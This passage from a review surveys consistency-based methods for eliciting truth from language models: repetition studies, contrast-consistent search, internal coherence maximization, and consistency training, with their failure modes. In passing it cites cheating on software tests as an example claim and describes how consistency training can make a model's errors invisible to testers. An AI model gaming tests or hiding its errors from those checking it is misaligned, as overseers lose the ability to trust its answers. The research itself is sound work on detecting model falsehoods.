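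Neither repetition study reworded its questions, so a paraphrase might have exposed some of the repeated errors. In the reformulation test, GPT-5.4-mini got 1.1% of the original questions wrong, so it can have been wrong on every version of at most 1.1% of them. Those questions were easy for the model, so this limit is a poor guide to obscure facts. The models in the repetition studies date from early 2025 or before. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but they do not necessarily repeat a smaller share of their mistakes.

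### Truth and its exact opposite

If true answers are always consistent, a program might find them by looking for consistency inside the model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text.

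1. The program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each group, which removes much of the difference between the two words.
3. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that "Yes" is right and p⁻ that "No" is right.
4. The program adjusts the probe, without using any correct answers, to make this penalty as small as possible across all questions:

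[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01. If a probe satisfies the negation rule, another probe that reverses all its judgements satisfies it equally well. The program can therefore divide the answers into two groups but cannot determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the set of judgements that matched the known answers more than half the time, so the method needs some labels.

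Constraints on three or more questions can distinguish the correct answers from their opposites. If P is true and Q is false, the correct answers to P, Q and "P and Q" are yes, no and no. Reversing them gives no, yes and yes, which is a contradiction. Other false answers may still satisfy the constraints.

### Other features that are just as consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that many features besides truth and its opposite can give a CCS penalty of zero. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of words. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a penalty of zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS finds them in practice.

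To test what CCS does find, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values.

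In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies, but did not include her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answers for companies while classifying other topics well.

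The consistency rule may also contribute little when CCS succeeds. A standard statistical method makes similar predictions by looking for the main difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, without requiring probabilities to add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search, but notes that the most prominent remaining feature might not be knowledge.

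Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to avoid simple distractions like "Banana", but not distractions that come from people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. A whole set of such beliefs can be consistent and false.

### Letting the model's own judgement decide

*Internal coherence maximization*, or ICM, adds a second criterion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a program that labels a set of claims as true or false and looks for the labels with the highest score:

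U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the program hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others, and sums the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. The weight α usually starts at 50. The program begins with eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck early.

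In one example, one claim says that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a second says the reverse. Another pair makes the same comparison between writing correct code and cheating on software tests. The consistency rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which only narrows the options to four combinations. The choice among these depends on the model's existing views, and the labels that favour honesty and correct code are selected because that combination is the most natural to the model.

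Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and measured the models' accuracy on new examples. The last column shows the result of training on labels from outside the model. These were correct answers for the first two tests and one person's preference per example for Alpaca.

| Test | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
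| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca (comparing chatbot responses) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The TruthfulQA result needs a large qualification. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consistency rule for this test used the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule required all four to have the same label, so a model that labelled one as wrong would label the others correctly too. The rules for the other two tests did not use the correct labels in this way.

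Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. A tester without an answer key would not have known when to stop. They got nearly as much benefit from a simpler method that feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples and removes contradictions after each round. With this method, further training closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. Those trained with label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%.

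These methods seem to bring out knowledge a model already has, and they fail when that knowledge does not include what the tester wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that such methods succeed when the model's initial expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. A tester who suspects the model of a false belief has reason to doubt that this condition is met.

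In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, the simpler feedback method and several others under less favourable conditions. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution from a pair of solutions to a mathematics problem. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that nobody would notice such a failure without correct answers to compare with.

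### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. The main objection is that this training rewards consistency, and false answers can be consistent with each other. In the bridge example, the easiest way to remove the contradictions is to change the true answer about 1934, which leaves five false answers instead of four.

Training can raise accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and training makes it always give whichever answer it used to give more often. Before training, it was right 70% of the time on 60 questions and 30% of the time on the other 40. Its accuracy rises from 54% to 60%, because it now gets the 60 questions right every time. But it also gets the other 40 wrong every time, so asking them again no longer produces contradictions that would reveal the errors.

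A model can reduce contradictions even more easily by giving the same answer to almost every question of one kind. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained LLM judges to make their verdicts on a whole set of rules fit those on the individual rules. Contradictions fell substantially, but Qwen3-8B then answered yes to almost every question about a full set of rules. Gemma-4-31B, trained by the same recipe, did not, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the reward.

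A gain in consistency does not show whether accuracy has changed. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the logical structure of implications. Under two common training methods, the model then changed its prediction about half as often when the researchers rewrote a problem in an equivalent form, including forms absent from the training. However, this measure counts a repeated wrong prediction as consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compared the first and last passes through the training data in 482 runs and found that the average score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, went from 38.51% to 38.54%. This leaves out any change during the first pass, but it suggests that further consistency training taught the models almost no new facts.

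Defenders of consistency training can reply that a false belief is hard to maintain under many varied constraints. A false opening date has to fit the designer's life, the mayor's term and the newspaper reports. If ten separately learned facts each have an independent 20% chance of exposing the false date, the chance that none of them does is only about 11%. If several facts contradict the date, changing the date becomes easier than changing all of them.

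The way models learn gives the reply some support. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory texts tend to prefer the correct answer, but that this might fail when the errors are internally consistent. It also points out a flaw in a common way of measuring the preference. Suppose half the texts give the correct answer and the other half are split equally among N false ones. A model that just copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N, so the correct answer wins every one-to-one comparison if N is 2 or more. If all the false texts repeat the same mistake, N is 1 and the correct answer loses this advantage.

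The best evidence for the reply comes from a system that looks up documents before it answers. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), training the system only for consistency also made it more accurate on trivia questions. The documents may have helped by giving it information from outside the model, as BeliefBank's constraints did. The training also penalised the system for moving too far from its original behaviour, which discourages empty answers that are the same every time.

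The researchers concede that their method can produce consistent wrong answers, but they prefer these to inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. Consistent errors may be better for someone using the system, but inconsistent errors are better for a tester without an answer key, because they leave a contradiction to investigate.
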